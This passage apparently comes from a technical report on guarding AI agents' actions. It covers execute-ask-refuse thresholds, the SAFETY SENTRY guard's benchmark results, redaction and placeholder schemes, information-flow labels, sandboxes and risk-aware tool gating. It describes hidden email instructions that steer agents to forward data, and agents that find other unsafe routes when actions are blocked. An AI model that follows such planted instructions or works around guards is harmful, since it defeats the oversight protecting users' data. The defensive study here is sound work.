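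To apply this, the developer needs records of how reviewers have decided each kind of case and which decisions were right. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many reviewers may be enough if one person's record is too short, since people tend to make similar mistakes. They tested their method with three simulated reviewers: one accurate, one biased against a group of people and one inconsistent. They report that learning to defer led to fairer and more responsible decisions in all three scenarios. However, simulated reviewers don't get tired or change their habits, so it is uncertain how well the method would work with real ones.

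### Limited reviewer time

The price of €2 is only right if a reviewer is always free. If an agent service proposes 1,000 actions an hour and the guard escalates 10% of them, reviewers receive 100 questions an hour. At two minutes per question, three reviewers working without breaks can answer 90, so the backlog grows by ten every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 questions are waiting, each from an agent that has stopped work.

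*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* covers cases where the limit is how fast somebody can process the questions. The designer then fixes the share of cases that the program may pass on, instead of setting a price for each one. Chow solved this version too. The designer can raise c in the formulas above until the number of questions fits the reviewers' time. For a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions, raising c from €2 to €20 narrows the band from 0.04–0.95% to 0.40–0.59% and leaves only the questions that save at least €20 each.

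*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes separate limits on abstentions for positive and negative cases. With this approach, a company could limit a guard's questions about harmless actions without limiting its questions about harmful ones.

It may seem natural to give the reviewer the riskiest actions first, but that wastes her time. Suppose she catches half of the harmful actions and has to choose between these three, with B = €50 and c = €2 for each:

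| Action | Chance of harm | Possible loss | Best choice without her | Average loss without her | Average loss if she reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with a version history | 10% | €20 | Execute | €2 | €3 |
| Emailing a client's report to a new address | 0.4% | €10,000 | Execute | €40 | €22 |
| Uploading credentials to an unknown server | 60% | €10,000 | Refuse | €20 | €3,002 |

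She should review the email, which has by far the lowest chance of harm. The edit doesn't need her review because someone can easily reverse it. The upload is so dangerous that the guard should refuse it without asking her, since her approval could only make matters worse. Asking is most useful when the possible loss is large and the guard cannot determine whether to execute or refuse, because her answer is then most likely to change the outcome.

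### A guard trained to execute, ask or refuse

The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* chooses between the same three responses, but it learned them from labelled examples instead of estimating costs. It is a small language model with four billion parameters. For each proposed action, it receives the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and any recorded preferences of the user, and assigns a probability to each response. The guard then applies these conditions in order:

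1. If "refuse" has the highest probability, refuse the action.
2. Otherwise, divide the probability of "execute" by the sum of the probabilities of "execute" and "ask". If the result is at least τ, execute the action.
3. If it is lower than τ, ask.

An operator who wants more oversight can raise τ, so that some actions that would have been executed prompt a question instead. Lowering τ to reduce the number of questions doesn't let through any action that the guard would have refused, because the first condition doesn't depend on τ.

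The probabilities measure the model's confidence in each label, so the operator can't read them as probabilities of harm. With τ = 0.68, the guard may execute actions whose probability of harm is far above 0.02%, or ask about actions far below it. The second condition also ignores the probability assigned to "refuse". If the model assigns 0.50 to "execute", 0.05 to "ask" and 0.45 to "refuse", the result is 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, and the action runs even though "refuse" was almost as probable as "execute".

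#### Data and labels

The ShanghaiTech University researchers set up nine working office systems with invented content, including a file server, a ticketing system, patient records and a password store. An agent performed tasks on them without making safety judgements, and each of its steps became a record. They added tasks from five public tests of agents, which supplied about half of the 9,203 records. The researchers used 7,767 records for training and 1,436 for testing, and kept the ninth system, an email server, out of both sets.

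Two language models independently labelled each record using a list of 14 patterns. In four patterns, such as a search that only reads data, the agent should act. In five, such as an instruction that matches two files of the same name, it should ask a question. In the other five, which include stealing credentials and destroying audit records, it should refuse even if someone claims to have authorised the action. The researchers settled disagreements between the two models and checked the whole test set themselves. They report 92% human agreement on the test labels.

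Some tasks came with a short statement of the user's preferences, which could change the right answer. In one case, an agent tries to create a public link to a customer document without a password or an expiry date. One user's statement requires both a password and an expiry date, so the guard should ask. Another user has approved links without a password because the document is already public, so the guard should execute the same call.

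#### Error rates

*SAFETY SENTRY* measures two errors at the line between executing and asking. The over-ask rate is the share of safe actions that the guard sends to a person, and the under-ask rate is the share of actions needing a person that it executes without one. The researchers gave the same test to large models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek:

| Model | Correct responses | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Harmful actions refused |
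|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry (τ = 0.68) | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 57.3% |

Most of the large models tend to execute actions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely asks needless questions, but it executes almost half of the actions that a person should review first.

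The small guard had an advantage in this comparison, however, because it trained on thousands of cases labelled with the same 14 patterns as the test, while the large models received only a short prompt summarising the patterns. Part of the gap must come from the guard's training on how these researchers draw the lines. On an email server that was new to the guard, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 18 percentage points to 4.5 (85.4% against 80.8%). Its over-ask rate there was higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7 (16.5% against 11.5%), but its under-ask rate was much lower (7.7% against 20.5%).

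The difference between an over-ask rate of 5% and one of 16.5% matters a great deal when reviewers are scarce. Suppose 970 of 1,000 actions an hour are safe. The guard would send reviewers about 49 needless questions an hour at 5% and 160 at 16.5%. If each takes two minutes to answer, the needless questions alone would occupy fewer than two reviewers at the lower rate and more than five at the higher one.

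The guard followed users' preferences better than the large models did. The test used pairs of records that differed only in whether they included a statement of preferences that changed the right answer. The guard was right in 88.4% of cases without the statement and 87.0% with it, while GPT-5.5 fell from 69.6% to 52.2%. Contradictory or outdated statements caused more trouble, raising the guard's under-ask rate from 5.7% to 12.0% in a separate test of 100 cases.

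One of the guard's mistakes involved second-hand authority, a pattern it should ask about. A user passed on a colleague's claim that the data protection officer had approved administrator rights for him. The model gave "execute" a probability of 0.892 and "ask" only 0.073, so the guard would have asked only with τ above 0.92. Correcting such a confident mistake would take a large change to the threshold, which would cause many needless questions.

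#### Choosing τ

The researchers chose τ = 0.68 because it minimized the sum of the two error rates on the test set. Choosing a threshold on the test data can make the results look better than they are, so they repeated the selection with separate data. This gave τ = 0.65 and nearly the same error rates, 4.6% and 5.1%.

Minimising the sum gives one percentage point of needless questions the same weight as one point of missed ones. If 970 of 1,000 actions are safe and the other 30 need a person, one point is 9.7 needless questions or 0.3 missed ones. At €2 per question, these cost the same only if a missed question costs about €65 on average. A company that expects a larger average loss should set τ higher.

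The same criterion gave a τ of 0.78 for the password store, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for the ticketing system. *SAFETY SENTRY* presents this as evidence that riskier systems call for more caution. That conclusion is reasonable, but the criterion does not measure harm, so the differences can only reflect how the model's probabilities and errors vary between systems.

The low under-ask rate may also depend on the training run. When the researchers retrained the same design to compare two technical settings, the rate was 16.0%. In a test with different agent software and models, it ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%. The researchers acknowledge that finding a good τ for a new setting may take trial and error, and they intend the guard to be one of several layers of protection. The guard adds 1.57 seconds to each step, which takes the agent 3.75 seconds on its own.

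### Bands of risk in access control

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) proposed a computer security scheme with outcomes besides allowing or denying access. It was meant for organisations that assign a sensitivity level to each document and a clearance to each employee. The traditional rule allows an employee to read a document if her clearance is high enough and she belongs to the right categories, and otherwise denies access. Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, observed that people often need exceptions to this rule. These exceptions require slow human approvals, and nobody adds up the risk they create.

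Their system calculates the risk of each access as the probability of damage multiplied by its value, which is pL in the notation above. It allows access if the risk is below a "soft boundary" and denies access if the risk is above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access with measures that reduce the risk, such as recording the access in more detail, requiring a review, running the user's program in an isolated environment or limiting how fast data can leave. This middle range can be split into several bands with different measures.

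If the lines are set by expected damage, pL, instead of probability, a designer does not need a separate threshold for each size of loss. The lower line derived earlier, p = c/(hL), becomes pL = c/h, which is the same for every action. With c = €2 and h = 0.136, it is about €15. The upper line is close to (B − c)/(1 − h), or about €55, as long as L is much larger than B. A designer with such a reviewer could therefore have the guard ask for review whenever the expected damage is between €15 and €55.

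Cheng and colleagues estimate the probability of a leak partly from the gap between a person's clearance and the document's sensitivity. In their illustration, someone cleared for level 6 has a 5.7% chance of deliberately leaking a level 6 document. The chance rises to 26.9% for someone cleared for level 5 and almost 100% for level 4. They admit that these numbers are guesses, which an organisation would have to adjust with experience, but argue that every access policy depends on guesses, including one that only allows or denies.

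Each user also receives a risk budget, similar to the limit on a credit card. An access between the boundaries reduces the budget by the amount its risk exceeds the soft boundary. With a soft boundary of €15, an access with an expected damage of €40 would use €25, so a user with a budget of €100 could make four of them. Managers would later compare the risk each user took with the results they achieved. The organisation can also move the boundaries. Cheng and colleagues describe a brokerage that accepts more risk during a market crisis, when a trader without information could lose a lot of money, and less in quiet times.

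A budget of this kind could also limit an agent that takes many small risks in succession. But if only the excess over the soft boundary counts, the agent can make any number of accesses just below it without using any of the budget. The version that Cheng and colleagues built into an IBM data-analysis system avoids this by deducting the whole estimated risk of each request. Somebody must also be accountable for the budget. An employee has a reason to use hers carefully, because her managers will judge how she used it, but an agent's budget would have to belong to the person or team that deploys the agent.

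*Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises two objections to such schemes. A malicious user may do damage before the mitigating measures take effect, and estimating the risk may take too long in a large system. The first objection also applies to agents, so for an irreversible action such as the email to the auditor, a measure in the middle band must work before or during the action.

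Redaction meets that condition, and a designer can compare it with asking in the same way. Suppose masking the sensitive columns of a file prevents 80% of the expected harm and costs €5 because the file becomes less useful. At a 0.5% chance of losing €10,000, the average cost is €15 for sending the masked file, about €45 for asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, and about €50 for executing or refusing. With a reviewer who caught every harmful action, asking would cost €2 and be the best choice.

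## When can removing or masking information make an action acceptable?

Redaction suits an action that is dangerous only because of the data it carries. In the auditor's report, that data is the names, addresses and account numbers on the second sheet. If the guard can remove them and still send a useful file, it doesn't have to ask the manager.

Redaction can make an action acceptable only if the guard finds every sensitive value, the remaining fields do not identify anyone, and the auditor does not need the removed fields.

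### Where redaction can act

If a guard masks the second sheet before the agent reads it, the agent has no bank details to pass on. Masking at this point also keeps the details from the company that runs the model, which would otherwise receive them because the software adds every tool result to the next prompt. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from an audit of agent logs in which a debugging command printed an access key along with a running program's settings, and the key stayed in the prompt on later turns. But masking this early also removes data the agent needs for permitted steps, such as checking whether two customers share an account.

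The guard can instead let the agent read everything, then redact the arguments of the tool call. Here the call may contain only the file's name, so the guard has to open the file, make a masked copy and attach it.

A check at the exit, for example on the mail server, examines the finished message, including anything the email tool added, such as earlier messages in the thread. However, it has little information about the task. If a model releases its text in pieces, a forbidden string can be split across two of them. The guard in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) holds back the piece that would complete the string.

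Information shown to reviewers may need redaction too. If the company pays contractors to approve its agents' emails, the approval request shouldn't show them bank details that even the auditor isn't allowed to see.

### Detecting, replacing and restoring values

Detection software usually combines fixed patterns, which suit email addresses and access keys, with a program trained to recognise names and places. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 1,300 invented texts containing 4,014 marked sensitive passages. The patterns caught every email address but missed every person's name. With Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, added to the patterns, 12.3% of people's names, 25.9% of organisations' names and 79.8% of employee numbers still got through.

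In a letter that names 200 customers, a miss rate of 12.3% would leave about 25 names visible. Names in a spreadsheet are easier to mask because the guard can mask a whole column, although names may also appear in a comments column. Agyemang and colleagues' software has a strict mode that refuses a request if the detector is less than 50% confident about a passage. A guard with an approval gate could ask a person at that point.

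Once the guard has found a value, it can delete it, generalise it or put a placeholder in its place. One row of the auditor's file might change like this:

| Version | Customer | Address | Account | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria Peeters | 14 Mill Lane, Ghent | 5390-0754 | €1,240 |
| Deletion | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) | €1,240 |
| Generalisation | Private customer | East Flanders | Belgian account | €1,240 |
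| Placeholder | CUSTOMER_17 | ADDRESS_17 | ACCOUNT_17 | €1,240 |

Deleting a value reveals the least, but it also removes the link between, for example, two payments by the same customer. Replacing the value with a more general one keeps some of its meaning. Replacing it with a placeholder keeps the relations between rows, because the same value always gets the same placeholder. The guard can also reverse this replacement, since it stores a table that links each placeholder to the real value.

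The guard then runs the action with the replacements in place and restores real values only for destinations authorised to receive them. Suppose the agent also has to refund Maria Peeters. It can call the payment tool with ACCOUNT_17, and the guard inserts the real number as the call goes to the bank. If the agent writes ACCOUNT_17 in the email to the auditor, the guard leaves the placeholder as it is.

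Restoring masked values therefore requires a rule about where they may go, as well as a table of placeholders. Xia and Park's SlotGuard software checks that a placeholder exists in the session's table, has the expected type and stays within the permitted folders. In one test, it rejected all 64 forged or malformed placeholders. In another, with 24 difficult inputs, it missed one, the full path to an administrator's private login key.

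However, SlotGuard protects data from the model's provider and treats the agent's tools as trusted. Such a system could restore every account number in the attachment just before the email tool sends it to the auditor.

### Monitors that change actions

The theory of such guards is older than language-model agents. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described a monitor as a machine that receives the sequence of actions a program wants to take and outputs the sequence that takes effect. They distinguished four types by what the machine can do:

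- A truncation automaton passes actions on until the next one would break the rule, and then halts the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can halt the program, drop actions and add them.

Redaction takes an edit automaton, which suppresses the email with the original file and inserts one with the masked file.

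Enforcement is sound if everything that takes effect obeys the rule. It is transparent if the monitor preserves the meaning of every sequence that already obeyed the rule. With σ for the intended sequence, τ for the output and P for the rule, the two conditions are:

- soundness: P(τ) holds
- transparency: if P(σ) holds, then σ and τ are equivalent.

A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. A guard that misclassifies an invoice number as an account number and masks it in a harmless email isn't transparent either.

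Transparency doesn't restrict what the guard does with sequences that break the rule. If the original email breaks the rule, the guard may send a masked file, an empty file or nothing, and all three count as correct enforcement. A guard can therefore meet both conditions and still send the auditor nothing she can use.

Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only "safety" rules, meaning rules whose violation no later action can repair. For example, a rule might require a log entry for every export of customer data. A program that has exported data but not yet logged it is in breach, but can repair the breach by writing the entry. A monitor that only halts would have to stop the program at the export, even if the program was about to write the entry. An edit automaton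 can hold the export until the entry arrives, or write the entry itself.

Holding an action is harder with an agent, because it often needs the result of one call to choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues recognised this problem in interactive programs and defined a stricter standard for them, "precise" enforcement, which requires the monitor to release each action of a valid sequence before checking the next.

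Their monitors also check one sequence at a time, so they can't enforce some privacy requirements. Whether an email reveals who a customer is depends on how it would have differed for another customer, which can't be determined from that email alone. In practice, a guard checks a substitute condition, such as "no column contains a name", but this check can be wrong about whether the email identifies the customer.

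### Three audits

Suppose the auditor wants to check the quarter's sales against the company's ledger. She needs the date, amount and invoice number of each sale. The guard replaces customers' names with placeholders and deletes their addresses and account numbers. The auditor can still add up the sales, look for duplicate invoices and count the customers, so masking is enough.

Now suppose the file covers 2,000 customers, each with one purchase, and the guard leaves in the postcode, the month of purchase and the product category. With 100 postcodes, 12 months and 20 categories, there are 24,000 combinations. If customers were spread evenly at random, about 92% would have a unique combination. Anyone who knows that a neighbour bought a hearing aid in August could find her row and see what she paid.

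Removing the product category lowers the share of unique customers to about 19%. If the guard also replaces postcodes with ten regions and months with quarters, each combination in a full year's file has 50 customers on average. But real customers are not spread evenly, and the only hospital in a region would still stand out.

Detectors do little to prevent identification by description. Agyemang and colleagues included 200 texts that identify people this way, for example as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. After detection and replacement, some of the identifying wording remained in 95.0% of the marked passages, and having a second model rephrase the text reduced this only to 94.1%. The best combination of methods reduced it to 43.6%, mostly because it answered many requests on the user's own computer without sending anything out. These figures count a passage if any four-character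 string from it survives, so some of the remaining text would not identify anyone. Only 11.4% of the passages survived detection and replacement word for word.

*RedacBench* (2026), a test of redaction by language models, reports that existing methods often miss information that is sensitive because of its meaning, or else remove too much. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) measured what happens when models revise their answers to remove such information instead of refusing. Across 13 models, the average leakage rate fell from 0.78 to 0.51, so about half of the answers still leaked something, and the usefulness score fell by 9.8%.

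In the third audit, the auditor has to match payments to bank accounts, so she needs the field that the guard removed. The email tool reports success, the agent tells the manager it has sent the report, and the manager considers the task finished. The auditor may notice days later that the field is missing, or she may match the payments by date and amount instead and get some wrong.

Realistic substitutes can mislead people who receive them. SlotGuard replaces an access key with an invented one in the same format, because a model plans better with something that looks like a key. But an auditor who received invented account numbers would find that none existed and might suspect fraud, so a placeholder that leaves the system should be recognisable as one.

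### How much usefulness agents lose

Xia and Park tested how well agents work with masked data by giving four language models 200 synthetic tasks, mostly from programming work, and comparing several ways of masking file paths and access keys. Generic redaction replaces a path with the word "PATH". Typed placeholders add a code so the model can tell one path from another. The SlotGuard method also keeps the parts that help the model choose a tool. For example, it turns `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into something like `REPO_ROOT_1/legal/SENSITIVE_DOC_1.pdf`, which still shows the folder's role and the file type.

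| Tasks completed with | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SlotGuard | 93.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 31.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Typed placeholders also left 23.5% of 852 planted credentials exposed, because some appeared in fragments that a reader could put back together. SlotGuard links such fragments and leaked none of the credentials.

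These tasks depend heavily on file names, so the drop to 2.5% probably overstates how much generic redaction would hurt an agent that writes emails. Xia and Park also planted the sensitive values themselves, and nobody tried to reconstruct them from the surrounding text. In another test, with 160 items from simulated office work, SlotGuard again came close to the unmasked results, but that test measured only whether the model picked the right file.

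How masked information is replaced seems to affect usefulness more than leakage. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared uniform redaction of messages between agents with a mixture of pseudonyms, encrypted values and rewritten text, using the same decisions about which recipient may see what. Leakage was 29.59% with uniform redaction and 29.25% with the mixture, and both kept 94.1% of the authorised disclosures. To reduce that leakage, a developer would have to improve the decisions about what to mask.

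### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is a stricter way to keep data from the wrong recipient. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, and anything computed from the data inherits the label. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against that tool's rules. For example, if the labels allow the manager and the auditor to read the sales totals, and the manager and the accounts department to read the bank details, only the manager may read a text based on both.

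*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines such labels with a kind of placeholder. Its system, FIDES, stores untrusted text, such as the body of an email, in a variable that the agent can pass to a tool without reading it. FIDES is meant to protect the agent from hostile instructions, not to keep the text confidential, but the results still show what happens when an agent works without seeing its data.

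Some tasks take the same steps whatever the data contain, such as forwarding the last three emails to a colleague. Others depend on the content, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if one of the emails asks for it. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the 97 ordinary tasks of AgentDojo, without any attacks:

| Environment | Tasks that depend on the content | Completed without hiding or rules | Completed with hiding | Completed with hiding and rules |
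|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 42.9% | 93.3% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Hiding content reduced task completion most in banking and messaging, where many tasks depend on that content. Part of the loss came from the model, which sometimes confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. But hiding content also helped the agent complete tasks under the rules. When an agent without variables read an untrusted email, the rules blocked many of its later actions, and it completed only 37.5% of banking tasks and 20.0% of messaging tasks.

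The choice of rules also has a large effect on how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, in a separate AgentDojo test, a GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES rules, 62.5% under rules based on where each piece of data came from, and 83.7% with only the test's built-in defence against hostile instructions.

One reason for such losses is label creep, the spread of a sensitive label to everything an agent produces. Once the agent has opened the second sheet, even an email containing only the totals counts as confidential. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents that pass data to one another. With five agents and a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing all messages through a central coordinator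 raised the share of calls labelled sensitive by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it.

The simulation used no language model, and it counted every labelled call as a loss, although the rules might have allowed some of them. Its conclusion that somebody must be able to remove labels (declassification) is still plausible. Masking the second sheet would be a good reason to remove a label, provided the remaining fields don't identify anyone.

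### Telling the agent and the user

If the guard masks information in the file without telling the agent, the agent will say it sent the complete report. A short notice in the tool's result, such as "sent with names, addresses and account numbers masked", lets the agent tell the manager the truth or propose another way to do the task.

Agents also seem to plan better when they have information about the restrictions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES so that the agent receives the labels on its data and the rules for each tool. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the extended version completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, human interventions fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of completed tasks fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

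These gains may not come from the information alone. The new agent also has to justify revealing a variable, and it can ask the user to vouch for a source. If a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for it once instead of giving ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues gave the agent no similar way to ask for declassification, because whether someone may disclose private data depends on the case.

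Telling an agent that data has been removed can also create a risk. The label "bank account number" reveals what kind of data the guard removed, and the agent may try to find it in another file. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. That study concerned blocked actions rather than masked data, but it is a reason to apply the same masking to every tool that can reach the data.

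The manager and the auditor have more to gain from a notice. In the earlier calculation, sending the masked file cost €15 on average, with €10 from remaining harm and €5 from lost usefulness. The €5 could represent a 10% chance that the auditor needs a missing field, with a delay costing €50 if the file tells her whom to ask. If she doesn't find out in time and the resulting mistake costs €500, the lost usefulness rises to €50 and the total to €60. Silent masking would then be worse than sending the original file or sending nothing, each of which costs about €50.

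### Hiding data from the reviewer

Masking data in an approval request protects it but can hide what the reviewer needs to make a decision. Ligatti and colleagues noted that a monitor may be unable to enforce a rule that depends on a value hidden from it, and the same is true of a human reviewer. For example, a contractor approving a payment to ACCOUNT_17 can't tell that the masked account number belongs to a fraudster.

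For the email to the auditor, the contractor can decide without the digits. She needs the recipient, the purpose and a description such as "2,000 bank account numbers". For the payment, software could compare the hidden number with the one in the supplier's records and show her whether they match. If the decision depends on the content itself, for example on whether a medical note is relevant to an insurance claim, the company needs a reviewer who is allowed to read it. (What else an approval request should show is a separate subject, as is hiding an agent's own explanations from an automated reviewer.)

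*RedAct* (2026) provides some evidence that masked records can remain useful for checking. Its method removes proprietary know-how, not personal data, from records of agents' work. It removed 70.6% of the key items, while final answers, tool names and other audit evidence stayed at 91.0–96.6% of their original level. These figures measure how much evidence remains, not whether a reviewer using it would catch a harmful action.

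### Risks that redaction cannot reduce

Redaction does not help if the harm comes from the effect of the action. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder that may hold the only copy of someone's work. If the guard masks the folder's name, the command fails, and if the guard restores the name before the command runs, the files are deleted. A payment also fails without its amount or account number. If the guard changes €5,000 to €500, the result is a different payment, which may leave a bill unpaid.

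A message can still reveal information when all of its content is masked. Agyemang and colleagues do not try to hide when or how often a user makes requests, or that she made any at all. Even if the guard blacks out every word of an email from the finance manager to an insolvency lawyer, the email still reveals that the manager contacted the lawyer. The guard can prevent that only by not sending the email.

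## When is it enough to take away tools or permissions?

Taking away tools or permissions is enough when the agent can still do useful work without them and any harm it can still cause is small or easy to reverse. The agent continues its task with the same model, whereas handing the work to a weaker model is another form of capability downgrading, with different effects. For example, a guard can limit what the agent can delete, while masking a folder's name doesn't make the folder safe to delete.

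### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the authority its current task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 article on computer security and applies it to agents. It also draws on Hardy's 1988 "confused deputy", a program that works correctly until someone tricks it into misusing authority it should not have had.

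Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email. If the agent also has tools to forward and delete messages, a hostile instruction in the email may lead it to use them. Without those tools, it can't forward or delete messages, however persuasive the instruction is.

A developer can narrow permissions in several ways:

| Full permission | Narrower permission | What the agent can still do | Remaining risk |
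|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit files | Read files only | Analyse them and propose edits | It passes on what it reads |
| Send email | Write drafts | Prepare the message and attachments | The user sends a draft without checking it |
| Change the live database | Change a copy | Test the changes | The changes do damage when someone applies them to the real records |
| Spend up to €5,000 | Spend up to €200 | Make small purchases | It wastes €200 |
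| Use a permanent password | Use a credential that expires after an hour | Finish the current job | It misuses the credential within the hour |

### Reversible substitutes

Some narrower permissions replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, which can move the action below the review band. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder that has a 0.5% chance of holding the only copy of work worth €10,000. The expected damage is €50, which is within the review band of about €15 to €55 calculated earlier for a weak reviewer, so the guard should send the deletion to human review.

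Now suppose the agent can only move the folder to a recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days. If the owner would notice nine out of ten mistakes in that time, the expected damage falls to €5, and the guard can let the agent proceed without asking for approval.

A substitute doesn't always remove the need to ask. If the chance of losing the only copy were 5%, the recycle bin would reduce the expected damage from €500 to €50, so the guard would ask about the action instead of refusing it.

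Writing a draft is also reversible, but the auditor receives nothing until the manager sends it. If she sends it without opening the attachment, the bank details leave the company anyway. Unlike with an approval gate, the agent can do other work while the draft waits.

Programming agents can rely on version history in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control, and only read them if it isn't. Even an agent with permission to edit can't change the subfolder that holds the version history, so it can't erase the record needed to undo its edits. However, the history doesn't include work the user hasn't yet saved to it.

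### Sandboxing

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running an agent's commands. Codex has three levels of access. In read-only mode, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the default mode for version-controlled folders, it can also edit files and run commands in the project folder and temporary folders, but without network access. Full access removes these limits.

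On the user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so nobody has to predict what a command will do. Even a disguised delete command that gets past a guard's rules can't remove files outside the permitted folders. The cloud version of Codex makes passwords and access keys available only while it sets up the environment, and removes them before the agent starts work.

A sandbox also reduces how often an agent has to ask for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval.

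A sandbox only limits where an agent can do damage, so an agent with permission to edit the project folder can still delete a day's unsaved work there.

### Risk-aware causal gating

The limits of a sandbox usually stay the same throughout a task. Iyer and Babu propose risk-aware causal gating, which changes which tools the agent can use at every step. For each tool, the developer lists the facts that must hold before it can run, the facts it establishes, its cost, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. Searching and reading are low risk, reversible changes such as creating a draft are medium risk, and sending, deleting and paying are high risk.

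Before each step, the software determines which tools to show the agent:

1. If the agent has reached the goal, show no tools.
2. Otherwise, find the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current situation to the goal.
3. Select the tools in that chain that can run next.
4. Remove any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing.
5. If no tool remains, show the least risky tool that can obtain a missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can do so, withhold the risky tool and ask for the user's help.

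In Iyer and Babu's tests every tool has a cost of 1, so the score of a chain is:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ, which determines how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risky tool. Suppose an agent can reach its goal with one high-risk step or with three low-risk steps. With λ = 0, the scores are 1 and 3, so the software chooses the risky step. With λ = 2, the scores are 9 (1 + 2 × 4) and 3, so it chooses the three low-risk steps.

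In one test task, a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply:

| Step | What the software has on record | Next tool for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The folder and Dana's name | Search emails |
| 2 | Which email it is | Read email |
| 3 | The email's content and a confirmed recipient | Create draft |
| 4 | The finished draft | Send email |

The tool for sending email requires a confirmed recipient, so it can't become available before the third step, and the agent doesn't need it until the fourth. If Dana's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the thread to an outsider, the agent can't follow it while reading the email. If the user had asked only for a summary, the tool would never have become available.

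However, the hidden instruction is still in the agent's prompt at the fourth step, when it could lead the agent to add the outsider's address to the reply. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation. In the auditor example, confirming the auditor's address would unlock the email tool even though the attachment contained bank details, so the guard would still have to mask the details or ask the manager.

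#### Simulated results

Iyer and Babu compared five ways of choosing which of 100 tools to show. The simplest shows them all. Keyword filtering shows the ten that best match the wording of the request, and state-aware filtering shows every tool that can run at that moment. Risk-agnostic causal filtering shows the next tool in the shortest chain to the goal, without considering risk. The fifth is their own method.

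The experiment used 182 tasks with invented tool results. In 80 of these, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation for it. Combining each of the 80 with three versions of a hostile instruction gave 240 attacks. The agent was a simple program that obeyed a hostile instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool.

| Method | Medium- and high-risk tools shown per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
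|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword filtering | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 100% |
| State-aware filtering | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% |
| Risk-agnostic causal filtering | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware causal gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |

An unauthorised exposure is when the agent can see a medium-risk or high-risk tool at a step where it isn't authorised to use that tool. Keyword filtering hid most of the tools but stopped none of the attacks, probably because a tool for sending email matches the wording of almost any request about email.

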